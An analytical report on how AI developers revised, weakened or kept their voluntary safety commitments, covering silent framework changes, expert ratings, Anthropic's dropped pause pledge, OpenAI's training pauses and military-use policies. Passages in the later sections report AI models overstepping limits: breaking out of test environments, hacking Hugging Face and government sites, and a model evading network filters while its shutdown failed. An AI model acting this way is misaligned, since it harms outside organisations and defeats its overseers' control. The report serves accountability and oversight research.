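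A change counts as announced if someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It counts as partly announced if the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without explaining how it changed. Otherwise it is silent. The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account fails to identify, and it has two forms:

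strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Google DeepMind made 32 material changes to its framework between version 2.0 and version 3.0, which it released in September 2025. It announced 8 of them, partly announced 11 and did not announce 13. The rate of unannounced changes is 75% (24 of 32) under a strict count, which includes the partly announced changes, and 41% (13 of 32) under a lenient count, which excludes them.

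One partly announced change concerned the point at which a model speeds up AI research dangerously. Version 2.0 set that point at progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0 replaced the number and dates with "historical rates". Google DeepMind described its danger levels as "sharpened" in its announcement, so readers would know that something had changed but would be unlikely to guess that a figure had been removed.

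Eight of the 12 pairs came with some account of the revision. The other four were all from xAI, which published none. Across the eight pairs, the companies' accounts left out 64% of the material changes on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. Some of these omissions matter a good deal. In its first framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. The second version leaves outside evaluation to the company's discretion, and its 12-item changelog does not mention the change.

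The exact rates depend on how finely one divides the text. When Zhu counted sections of a framework instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. The figures also exclude five revisions that Zhu counts as fully disclosed because Anthropic published marked-up copies showing every edit. Anthropic didn't do this for its largest revision, which dropped the pause commitment in February 2026. It explained that decision at length, but on the strict reading, 58 of the revision's 86 material changes were silent.

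Companies have also replaced a framework file without giving it a new version number, as Meta did in March 2025 when it narrowed the description of the models its framework covered. Someone who had downloaded the earlier file would have had no reason to look for a newer one.

Weakenings, including removals and moves to other documents, make up 75% of the changes to existing commitments. But companies also added 173 commitments, and if we include those, weakenings make up only about half of all material changes. Neither figure shows whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because a company might add five minor commitments and remove one that mattered more than all of them.

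Weakenings were also harder to see than strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Companies seem to have failed to mention weakenings about as often as strengthenings, but when they did mention a weakening, they were more likely to be vague about it.

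Zhu uses this difference to test two explanations of the silence. The first is innocent oversight, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan described in a study of the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Each specialist in a large organisation sees only part of the work, so nobody sees everything that has changed. People writing a changelog would then miss many changes, but they should miss improvements about as often as weakened commitments. The second explanation, decoupling, fits the strict figures better, because it would lead a company to describe what it has added more readily than what it has loosened.

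The test isn't decisive, though. Zhu doesn't infer intent and points out that changelog writers may produce the same pattern because they are keen on the new parts, without wishing to hide the rest. The comparison also includes only 54 strengthenings. The pattern held in seven of the eight pairs, but in some of these it depended on only two or four strengthenings, and in Anthropic's first revision it ran the other way. Zhu also compared each policy with the company's description of it, so even a deliberate difference wouldn't show the gap Meyer and Rowan wrote about, which is between what an organization says and the work it does.

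The coding is another weakness. Claude models did the first pass and all the independent checks, and their maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies studied. Zhu, who wrote the coding rules and held the hypothesis being tested, settled the disputed cases. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50 commitments and agreed closely with Zhu on what had changed and in which direction. Agreement on whether the company had announced a change was about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even a tentative conclusion.

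Most of those disagreements were over whether to code an item as announced or partly announced, and the strict rate depends on that choice. The effect looks small, since the other two models' codes give strict rates of 52% and 55% for the sample, compared with Zhu's 58%. But nobody has yet compared the codes with a second human's.

Zhu also didn't calculate the same rate for other industries' commitments, such as hospital protocols or clothing brands' codes of conduct, so it's unclear whether 64% is unusually high.

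### Expert grades and the weakened pause pledges

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than documents. Its 37 indicators, in six areas, include safety benchmark results, serious incidents, the treatment of whistleblowers and military work. The institute also sent the nine companies a questionnaire, and five replied. This fourth and latest edition was published in July with evidence up to 3 June, so it does not cover the September accord or Anthropic's decision in November to hold back a model.

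Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the experts disagreed. The table shows the results beside the scores from the two earlier studies. The columns use different scales, so only the companies' rankings can be compared.

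| Company | White House promises (Wang and colleagues) | Framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Panel's grade, with score out of 4.3 |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (all of Google) | 20% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | Not scored | Not scored | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not scored | Not scored | D− (0.87) |
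| xAI | Not scored | 16% | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | Not scored | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not scored | Not scored | F (0.33) |

Small changes in the grades mean very little. The previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave OpenAI a C+, and OpenAI then lost the plus because its score slipped from 2.31 to 2.28. Anthropic's score went from 2.67 to 2.66, even though it had dropped its pause commitment between editions and the panel sharply criticised it for this. An overall grade is therefore a poor guide to what happened to any one promise.

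The panel's comments describe how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause if their models came near a danger threshold. Some of the new commitments depend on what competitors do. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". If each company may relax its safeguards when a rival does, one careless developer could lower the standard for all of them.

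Readers can check the panel's claim by comparing the texts. Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", according to its changelog. OpenAI's second framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, and this provision also appears in its changelog.

Anthropic began its retreat earlier and more quietly, in October 2024, when it replaced its general promise to pause or delay with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place at once. Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's account of the revision. Anthropic kept a narrower promise to pause training until February 2026, when it openly removed it.

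The obvious objection to the index is that the Future of Life Institute is a campaigner. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) points out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that Russell and other members of the panel share its concerns. These views affect the index's design as well as its grading. One indicator records whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire, and another whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company that sincerely thinks the danger is exaggerated is therefore likely to get less credit.

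Mistral, the French company that came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models, which customers can adapt and fit with their own safety controls. That is a reasonable complaint about the grade, but it doesn't explain why Mistral still hasn't published the safety framework it promised in Seoul in 2024. In general, the objections count against the institute's judgements more than against the facts it collected, so the index is most useful to readers who use its evidence and ignore its grades.

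Anthropic and OpenAI lead all three columns of the table, but the three assessments are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence to assess the frameworks, and all three groups read many of the same company publications, so a company that publishes a lot has an advantage in each assessment. Where the rankings differ, it is usually because the groups chose to count different things. Meta's framework, which describes threats in more detail, came just ahead of Google DeepMind's, but Meta came well behind Google DeepMind in the index, which also looks at research and actual testing.

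### The step from documents to conduct

The four measurements are fairly firm evidence that even the best frameworks leave the hardest decisions to the company's judgement, that companies revise them often, and that company summaries of the revisions omit much of what changed. The large American developers disclose far more than most competitors, but they disclose least on the subjects where outsiders most need information, such as security and how much risk the companies will accept.

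These findings don't show that the companies behave badly. A company that deletes a promise to run a test may still run it, perhaps because its engineers find the results useful. A high score doesn't show that a company behaves well either, because the company may only have learnt how to score well, as some of Nike's suppliers perhaps did. AI companies know what SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute look for, and adding a paragraph to a framework is much easier than delaying a model.

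A few cases in these studies do concern companies' conduct. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, which normally describes a model's tests, despite its commitment to share such results. Outsiders could see this because xAI had promised to publish something. Stelling and colleagues also note that Grok 4 exceeded limits on hacking ability in xAI's draft framework, and that the final framework, a month later, no longer contained those limits. The draft wasn't binding and the timing may be a coincidence, but a score for either document alone would not show this kind of sequence.

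The Future of Life Institute found similar mismatches. Meta's whistleblowing policy reads reasonably well, but Meta has actively enforced an agreement that forbids criticism of the company. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing of its model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". These cases happened to come to light, so they don't show how often companies keep their word. The institute also acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume it is true.

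A promise to pause is especially hard to assess this way, because a company can keep it for years without doing anything. Careful and careless companies behave the same until a model reaches the threshold and keeping the promise would require them to stop training.

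## AI commitments that became expensive to keep

In 2026 some models reached that point. OpenAI twice stopped part of its training. A few months earlier, Anthropic had removed its promise to pause. Other promises became hard to keep for different reasons. For example, a safety team wanted chips that could have served customers, and a government wanted to use a model for purposes its maker had ruled out.

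### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic used to call its Responsible Scaling Policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The promise always had an exception. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a malicious developer recklessly heading for a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

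Williams and Freund, giving their own views in a piece for the research organisation GovAI, point out that this exception made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. But it was in a footnote, many people thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

The promise was easy to keep in 2023, when language models did little more than chat. By early 2026, some of the safeguards it might soon require were more than any single company could put in place. RAND, a research institute, had described a level of security that would stop the most capable spy agencies, and judged it "currently not possible". A company that promised to wait for that level of security might wait for years.

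Anthropic was also finding it harder to show that its models were below the thresholds. One threshold was the ability to do all the work of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own aims. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed this threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

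The timing fits the cynical reading that Anthropic changed the threshold because a model was reaching it, but a company is also likely to rewrite a rule when it first has trouble applying it. Anthropic still did some of the work. It had promised a report on sabotage risk for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

An earlier change had similar timing. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first switched on its stricter safeguards, it amended a footnote so that its security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic announced the change and called it minor.

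### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 has two lists of safeguards. Anthropic promises to maintain those on the first list whatever its competitors do. They include the filters, access controls and security it already uses to keep its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. The second list contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will "strive to advance" but doesn't promise to follow alone. Protecting models from theft by foreign states is now on the second list.

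Williams and Freund say the two policies differ in their starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors were careless. Now it starts from looser ones and will tighten them if competitors tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar.

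Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety goals it describes as public targets rather than "hard commitments". It also added a Risk Report, due every three to six months, in which it has to explain how dangerous its models are and why it went ahead with them. The reports also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, if it thinks they pose significantly more risk than its public ones. Outside experts have to review a report only when the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has left a significant part of the report out of the published version.

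Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: its tests gave ambiguous results, governments had been slow to act, and no company could meet the highest requirements alone. It could have made those requirements easy to meet by defining them loosely, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. The old rules also gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could lead to a very expensive delay.

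The policy's main argument was that a company that pauses alone lets the least careful developers set the pace. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes the policy's claim that a lone pause "could result in a world that is less safe". This would be true if the careful company fell far behind, if its research or lobbying had been making other companies safer, and if nobody else slowed down in response. All three are plausible for a pause of several years, but much less so for a pause of a few weeks. OpenAI's later pauses suggest that a leading company can pause that briefly without falling far behind.

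The argument can also justify every company's decision to sell a dangerous model. Suppose five companies have models that would be equally useful to a terrorist. If four are already on sale, the fifth adds very little danger, so its maker can reasonably say that withholding it would achieve nothing. But each of the other four companies can say the same about its own model, so all five remain available to the terrorist. Anthropic seems to recognise this problem. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must approve any Risk Report that relies on this kind of comparison.

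Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0. They think a pause would have shown governments that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and they doubt that a report of unacceptable risk would attract as much attention if Anthropic released the model anyway. They also think a company that blames a lack of regulation should campaign harder for regulation. They say Anthropic will be "grading its own homework", because it still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

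On closer reading, they saw the new version more positively, particularly because the Roadmap and the Risk Reports let outsiders see more of Anthropic's plans and reasoning. The loss of the pause commitment worried them less than it worried other critics, partly because they had already thought a pause unlikely. They preferred an honest withdrawal to Anthropic keeping the promise and then either falling behind or using its exception, which would have required it to argue that its own model added little risk, even if that was false.

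Honesty is better than a promise nobody means to keep. But even a doubtful promise can restrain a company, because managers who want to break it have to do so in public and explain themselves to staff who believed it. Anthropic did this once, in February 2026, and won't have to do it again each time a model looks dangerous.

Anthropic has revised the policy three more times. In April it stated more clearly that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Because pausing is optional, its decision in November to hold back a model is weak evidence about the policy. It also reported meeting two of its roadmap goals, one of which was to launch some ambitious security research. A company can meet that goal just by starting the work, and Anthropic replaced it with more detailed ones.

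Later in April, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, which partly answers the complaint that the company evaluates itself. The May version mainly revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic had to decide whether to pause again that summer, after it mistakenly gave models internet access during testing and they got into other organisations' systems. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic published 186 pages on its safeguards and concluded that it didn't need to pause if it followed them. Anthropic reached that conclusion itself, although the 186 pages gave outsiders a lot to examine.

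### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date". While the team was using a chip, OpenAI couldn't use it to train a new model or run ChatGPT.

In May 2024, just after OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team, people familiar with the team told Fortune that it had never received anything close to the 20% of computing power it was promised, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. When US senators asked that summer whether OpenAI would honour the promise, Altman replied that it was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. This was a looser commitment than the one to the team, because "safety efforts" could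 include filtering a chatbot's answers, which OpenAI had to do anyway to sell the product.

In OpenAI's defence, the wording set no annual amount and the work was to take four years, so the company could say in 2024 that it still had time to deliver. It could also argue that controlling AI had become part of many teams' work and no longer needed a separate budget.

OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Because that amount was fixed, the promise should have become easier to keep as OpenAI acquired more. If OpenAI had 100 units then and 1,000 a few years later, the team's 20 units would fall from 20% of the total to 2%. But the team went short early on, when its share of the total would have been largest. OpenAI published no accounts of what the team received, so the best evidence comes from people who left or spoke to reporters.

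### Permission to follow a careless rival

OpenAI wrote an exception into its April 2025 framework before its next safety commitment became expensive to keep. The framework allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. A company that spends months on safeguards could otherwise lose customers to one that doesn't.

To use the clause, OpenAI has to confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall chance of severe harm. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that the company also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the rival's. Critics were already accusing the company of lowering its standards to release models faster, and twelve former employees had just argued in court that its planned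 restructuring would encourage it to cut more corners.

The clause is easier to defend than the compute promise, because OpenAI disclosed it in advance and would have to announce any use of it. It resembles the exception that Anthropic kept in a footnote. But OpenAI alone decides whether the conditions hold. A company under pressure to release a model is badly placed to judge whether a rival's safeguards are "comparable", especially if the rival publishes little about them.

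OpenAI didn't cite the clause when it slowed down in August 2026, even though its competitors were still training.

### OpenAI stops some of its training

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Under its framework, OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if the model can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on many well-defended systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

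Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …*, reports that OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a model that reached the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. Several safety advocates thought OpenAI's models had reached that level. OpenAI didn't say whether they had, and said it was reviewing the incident. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, agreed that the models met the definition of Critical on a plain reading. But the definition mentions flaws "of all severity levels", and Johnson thought OpenAI could argue that the flaws its models had used weren't serious enough.

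OpenAI had relied on the wording of its framework before. In February, critics complained that it had released GPT-5.3-Codex without some of the safeguards the framework required. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only if a model could also work alone for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability.

On 7 August OpenAI applied the rule to a different model, Astra, which it had not yet released. It announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra and would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. This is the clearest example of a company acting on an if-then commitment to its own disadvantage, and Axios wrote that it might be the first time a leading developer had slowed one of its own models because of hacking risks.

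OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and gets a score. OpenAI's largest planned run and much of its work on Astra were still on hold. The company said the new security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Its monitoring systems alone needed roughly 20% as much computing power as the work they monitored.

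Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on which sentence one reads. The sentence that Nolan quotes requires a halt only until OpenAI has *specified* its standards, which a company can do by writing a document. OpenAI may therefore have kept it, even though it continued some Astra training that met its new security rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also contains a stronger sentence, which requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a Critical model during development. OpenAI said that the Astra work it continued met its strictest requirements, but outsiders had no way to confirm this.

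On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical, and the company launched it within days. OpenAI had also begun to rewrite the framework, most of which dated from 2023. Like Anthropic, it decided to change its rules soon after they began to matter.

The August pause had several possible causes. OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra, so both an incident and a prior commitment gave it reason to pause. Staff were also leaving, including the head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, thought the effort was sincere but told Axios that even more researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic were also both preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reason to look careful but also to hurry. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and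 thought companies should take as long as they needed to reach a reasonable standard, rather than a fixed number of weeks.

### The second pause

The August measures didn't prevent another escape. On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to be offline used a gap in OpenAI's network filters to contact an outside chatbot, apparently for help with a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

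OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also took a definite loss by abandoning the training run of the model that had escaped, and planned to start a new one. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, the company expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

The reports of this pause link it to the escape and don't mention a threshold in the framework. OpenAI was also under heavy outside pressure. The Senate was investigating the Hugging Face attack, and Australia had just revealed that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after admitting that its agents had misbehaved on American government websites. Three days later it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of the model. Beaumont (2026) noted in *OpenAI delays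 latest model over security concerns* that this was the day before AI executives met President Trump. But OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns behind the delay. Astra had become more persistent, and the company thought this made it too likely to do things nobody had authorised.

The eleven-day pause in training may have hurt OpenAI less than it seems. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that demand for Astra was straining OpenAI's computers so badly that the company had stopped taking new customers for its $200 subscription. The pause may have freed computers to serve customers. This is unlikely to have been the motive, and there is no evidence that it was.

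OpenAI used its strongest models to attack the repaired system, and they found new routes to the internet and ways to escape from hardened virtual machines. OpenAI resumed training with internet access barred. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart on 23 October, but in November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dated the pause from 20 September to 1 October. For about three weeks after training resumed, people who followed the company's announcements could have thought it was still paused.

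During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases, of the kind used for aircraft, an "aspirational north star". If OpenAI turns this into a firm rule, the new promise will be expensive to keep from the first day.

### Weapons and surveillance

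Google's 2018 pledge ruled out weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. That October, Google dropped out of bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles and partly because it lacked some of the security approvals. Military demand for AI was growing quickly by February 2025, when Google withdrew the pledge. Five months later, the Pentagon awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

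In a blog post explaining the new principles, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on national security. This is a reasonable argument for doing some military work, and Google kept a general promise to respect international law and human rights. But Hassabis and Manyika didn't mention weapons, and the new principles don't include any specific use that Google will refuse. An employee who objected to a contract could point to a specific ban in 2018, but would now have to persuade managers that the risks outweigh the benefits.

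OpenAI made a similar change in January 2024, when it deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy. It kept a rule against using its models to develop weapons and said it wanted to allow some national security work.

Anthropic kept its limits on military use in February 2026, in the same week that it dropped its promise to pause. The Pentagon was already using its models on classified networks, under terms that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose and set a deadline. Amodei refused, saying that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons and that mass surveillance of citizens was incompatible with democracy.

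President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation normally applied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and the first court rulings were mixed.

The Pentagon's best argument was that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide what the armed forces may lawfully do. It said it had no plans to use AI for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic could reply that a company may choose what it sells, and that the law hasn't caught up with what AI can learn about people from data anyone can buy. The refusal was also narrow, since Anthropic accepted most military work and would drop its objection to autonomous weapons if models became reliable enough.

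The contract was small for a company with sales of about $14 billion a year. The supply-chain label put much more revenue at risk, because it could have driven away every customer that also worked for the Pentagon. Anthropic's Claude app did rise to the top of Apple's American download chart within days, but the company couldn't have known that would happen, and it's hard to believe that it provoked its own government to get more downloads.

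OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. It said the agreement contained similar limits, and it tightened the wording a few days later after criticism. Anthropic's argument against pausing alone would have applied here too, because its refusal let a competitor take the work, but it refused anyway. The two promises differed in their consequences for Anthropic, because a long pause would have stopped it from building better models and losing the Pentagon as a customer did not.

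### The cases together

| Case | Trigger | Cost of keeping the promise | Action | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's compute promise, 2023–24** | Competing demand for chips | A fifth of the computing power secured by July 2023 | Reportedly never delivered, then redefined | No public accounts |
| **Google's weapons pledge, 2025** | Growing military demand | Defence contracts | Withdrew it | Announced new principles without mentioning weapons |
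| **OpenAI's rival clause, 2025** | Competition | Customers lost to less careful rivals | Gave itself permission to adjust | Published in advance, with conditions |
| **Anthropic's pause commitment, February 2026** | Models near a threshold, with rivals not bound | A delay of unknown length | Dropped it | Explained openly, though it left many smaller changes unannounced |
| **Anthropic's military limits, February 2026** | A Pentagon ultimatum | A contract worth up to $200 million, and possibly many other customers | Kept them | Published its reasons before the deadline |
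| **OpenAI's first pause, August 2026** | A hacking incident and its own threshold | Two weeks of some training, and longer delays to other work | Paused in part | Announced on 7 and 18 August |
| **OpenAI's second pause, September 2026** | An escape | Eleven days and an abandoned training run | Paused | Announced five days after it began and about three weeks after it ended |

The companies dropped or loosened promises that would have held them back for as long as competition lasted. OpenAI's pauses each lasted a couple of weeks and came after something had visibly gone wrong. This fits the claim, drawn from Boltanski and Chiapello, that companies keep the concessions they can combine with growth. Anthropic's military limits fit that claim less well, because the possible loss was large and nobody knew how long it would last.

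Written commitments seem to have mattered most when companies were also under other pressure to keep them. OpenAI invoked its Critical threshold a month after its models had hacked another company, not in July, when outsiders first said a model had crossed it. Anthropic's limits were in its contract, but it also had employees and customers who wanted it to keep them.

Seven cases from three companies can't establish much, and they aren't all independent, since OpenAI's two pauses followed similar failures a few weeks apart. The table also includes only cases that became public, so it would miss a company that quietly sacrificed a lot to keep its word or quietly broke it. None of the three companies has yet stopped for months while its rivals carried on, the situation the original pause commitments were written for.

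## How far the comparison with other industries holds, and what it predicts

Seven cases from three companies are too few to show what will happen to the promises AI companies still have. Older industries supply many more cases, and people often argue from them to AI without spelling out the steps. Spelled out, the argument goes:

1. Voluntary promises tend to weaken when they become costly and nobody outside the company can verify them or punish a breach.
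2. AI companies' safety promises are voluntary and increasingly costly, and nobody outside can verify them or punish a breach.
3. So AI companies' safety promises will tend to weaken.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows, but it is modest. Companies can keep some promises while weakening most of them, and a company may drop a promise after finding a better way to reach the same goal.

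### How often promises weaken

The best-known cases make broken promises look more common than they are, because we know about them through scandals and lawsuits. The Ali Enterprises factory became famous because it burned down three weeks after it got its safety certificate. Factories with working exits are rarely written about. Tobacco companies' internal documents came out through lawsuits, which people bring against companies they already suspect.

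Studies that start from a long list of promises, whether or not they were kept, reduce this problem. In the results Lu and colleagues collected, between 8% and 39% of corporate emissions targets failed, depending on how many of the targets that disappeared were missed. Some of the targets that companies met were probably easy.

That range can't serve as a base rate for AI. Researchers don't agree on what to count. In Zhu's data on AI frameworks, the share of changes that weakened a commitment depends heavily on whether new commitments are counted as changes. Premise 1 can therefore suggest whether promises will get weaker or stronger, but not how many will change.

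Jiang and colleagues' findings seem to contradict this. The companies whose emissions targets drew the worst reaction from investors later cut their emissions more, so companies kept the expensive promises. But those promises already looked expensive when companies made them, which would have deterred any company that didn't intend to keep them. A promise that is cheap at first and becomes expensive later, like the pause commitments of 2023, doesn't deter such companies.

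The evidence on outside checks is also mixed. Outside certifiers made no clear difference to Responsible Care, and INPO's lowest grade didn't close Peach Bottom. The Alliance, which didn't face the threat of arbitration, did about as well as the Accord, although it was working under intense public attention after the Rana Plaza disaster.

Premise 1 is more accurate in a narrower form: a promise that was easy to make tends to weaken once it becomes hard to keep, unless somebody can both detect a breach and make it worse for the company than keeping the promise. The older record supports this fairly well.

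### What outsiders can see and punish

Premise 2 was nearly true in 2023 and is less true now. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an unusually open inspection in which outside researchers studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster.

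METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its own findings depended on them. Readers still have to trust METR because they can't see the evidence themselves, though that is better than having to trust the company. Even with access, METR couldn't settle everything, because much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, so the public wouldn't depend on one group's judgement.

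The White House accord of September 2026 sets similar expectations for all six companies that signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: controls on the model during training and use, an internal team that checks that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The internal team and the board committee are both supposed to make sure that problems get fixed.

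Premise 2 is strongest on punishment. The accord adds no legal duties, and President Trump told the companies to police themselves. The federal government also has a framework for reviewing advanced models before release, but joining is voluntary. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that officials wouldn't say whether they would publish the framework. Bogen told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluation could end up as "a checkbox exercise" without channels for reporting failed checks and a duty to fix what the evaluators find.

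Staff and reporters can penalize companies in ways the law doesn't. Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that, on the day of the signing, the New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Such exposure hurts, but it depends on someone leaking, and in this case it came after the models had hacked those systems.

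### Why AI companies might do better than older industries

Several heads of AI companies say they are afraid of what they are building. A catastrophe on the scale they describe would also harm them and their families, so they have a personal reason to want safeguards that work. Most executives in this history lacked such a reason. Nike's executives, for example, didn't have to work in the factories that made their shoes.

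A shortage of staff may also push companies towards caution. Amodei writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. "Almost without fail", he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls the general effect a "Race to the Top".

This is plausible, and it would mean that the labour market penalises some conduct that the law doesn't. But it's Amodei's own account of his company's influence, and he doesn't say which practices spread this way. Companies also copy each other when they weaken their commitments. By mid-2026 four of the largest American developers had weakened their pledges to pause, including Anthropic, whose recruiting was supposed to push the others to improve.

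Nuclear operators realised after Three Mile Island that an accident at one company can hurt the rest. Something similar may have happened in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that models had got out of their test environments. The accord specifically covers models that hack other systems in unintended ways. But American AI companies compete with each other, which nuclear operators hardly did, and no regulator yet has a routine power to stop their training runs, whereas the nuclear regulator could close a plant.

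### Why they might do worse

An AI company may expect to gain far more by breaking its safety commitments than a clothing brand ever could by breaking its code of conduct. According to Basu, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion in its draft share prospectus, while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI postponed its own share sale until it could make "confident safety decisions", yet it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. People who think AI could end the world often also think it could make its owners extraordinarily rich, so their temptation to break safety commitments grows along with their fear.

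Safety standards also become outdated faster in AI than in other industries. A fire door that was adequate in 2013 still works, but OpenAI was already rewriting its framework by the time a model crossed its highest threshold for hacking. This makes it harder to judge a company that loosens its safety rules, because never revising them would also be negligent.

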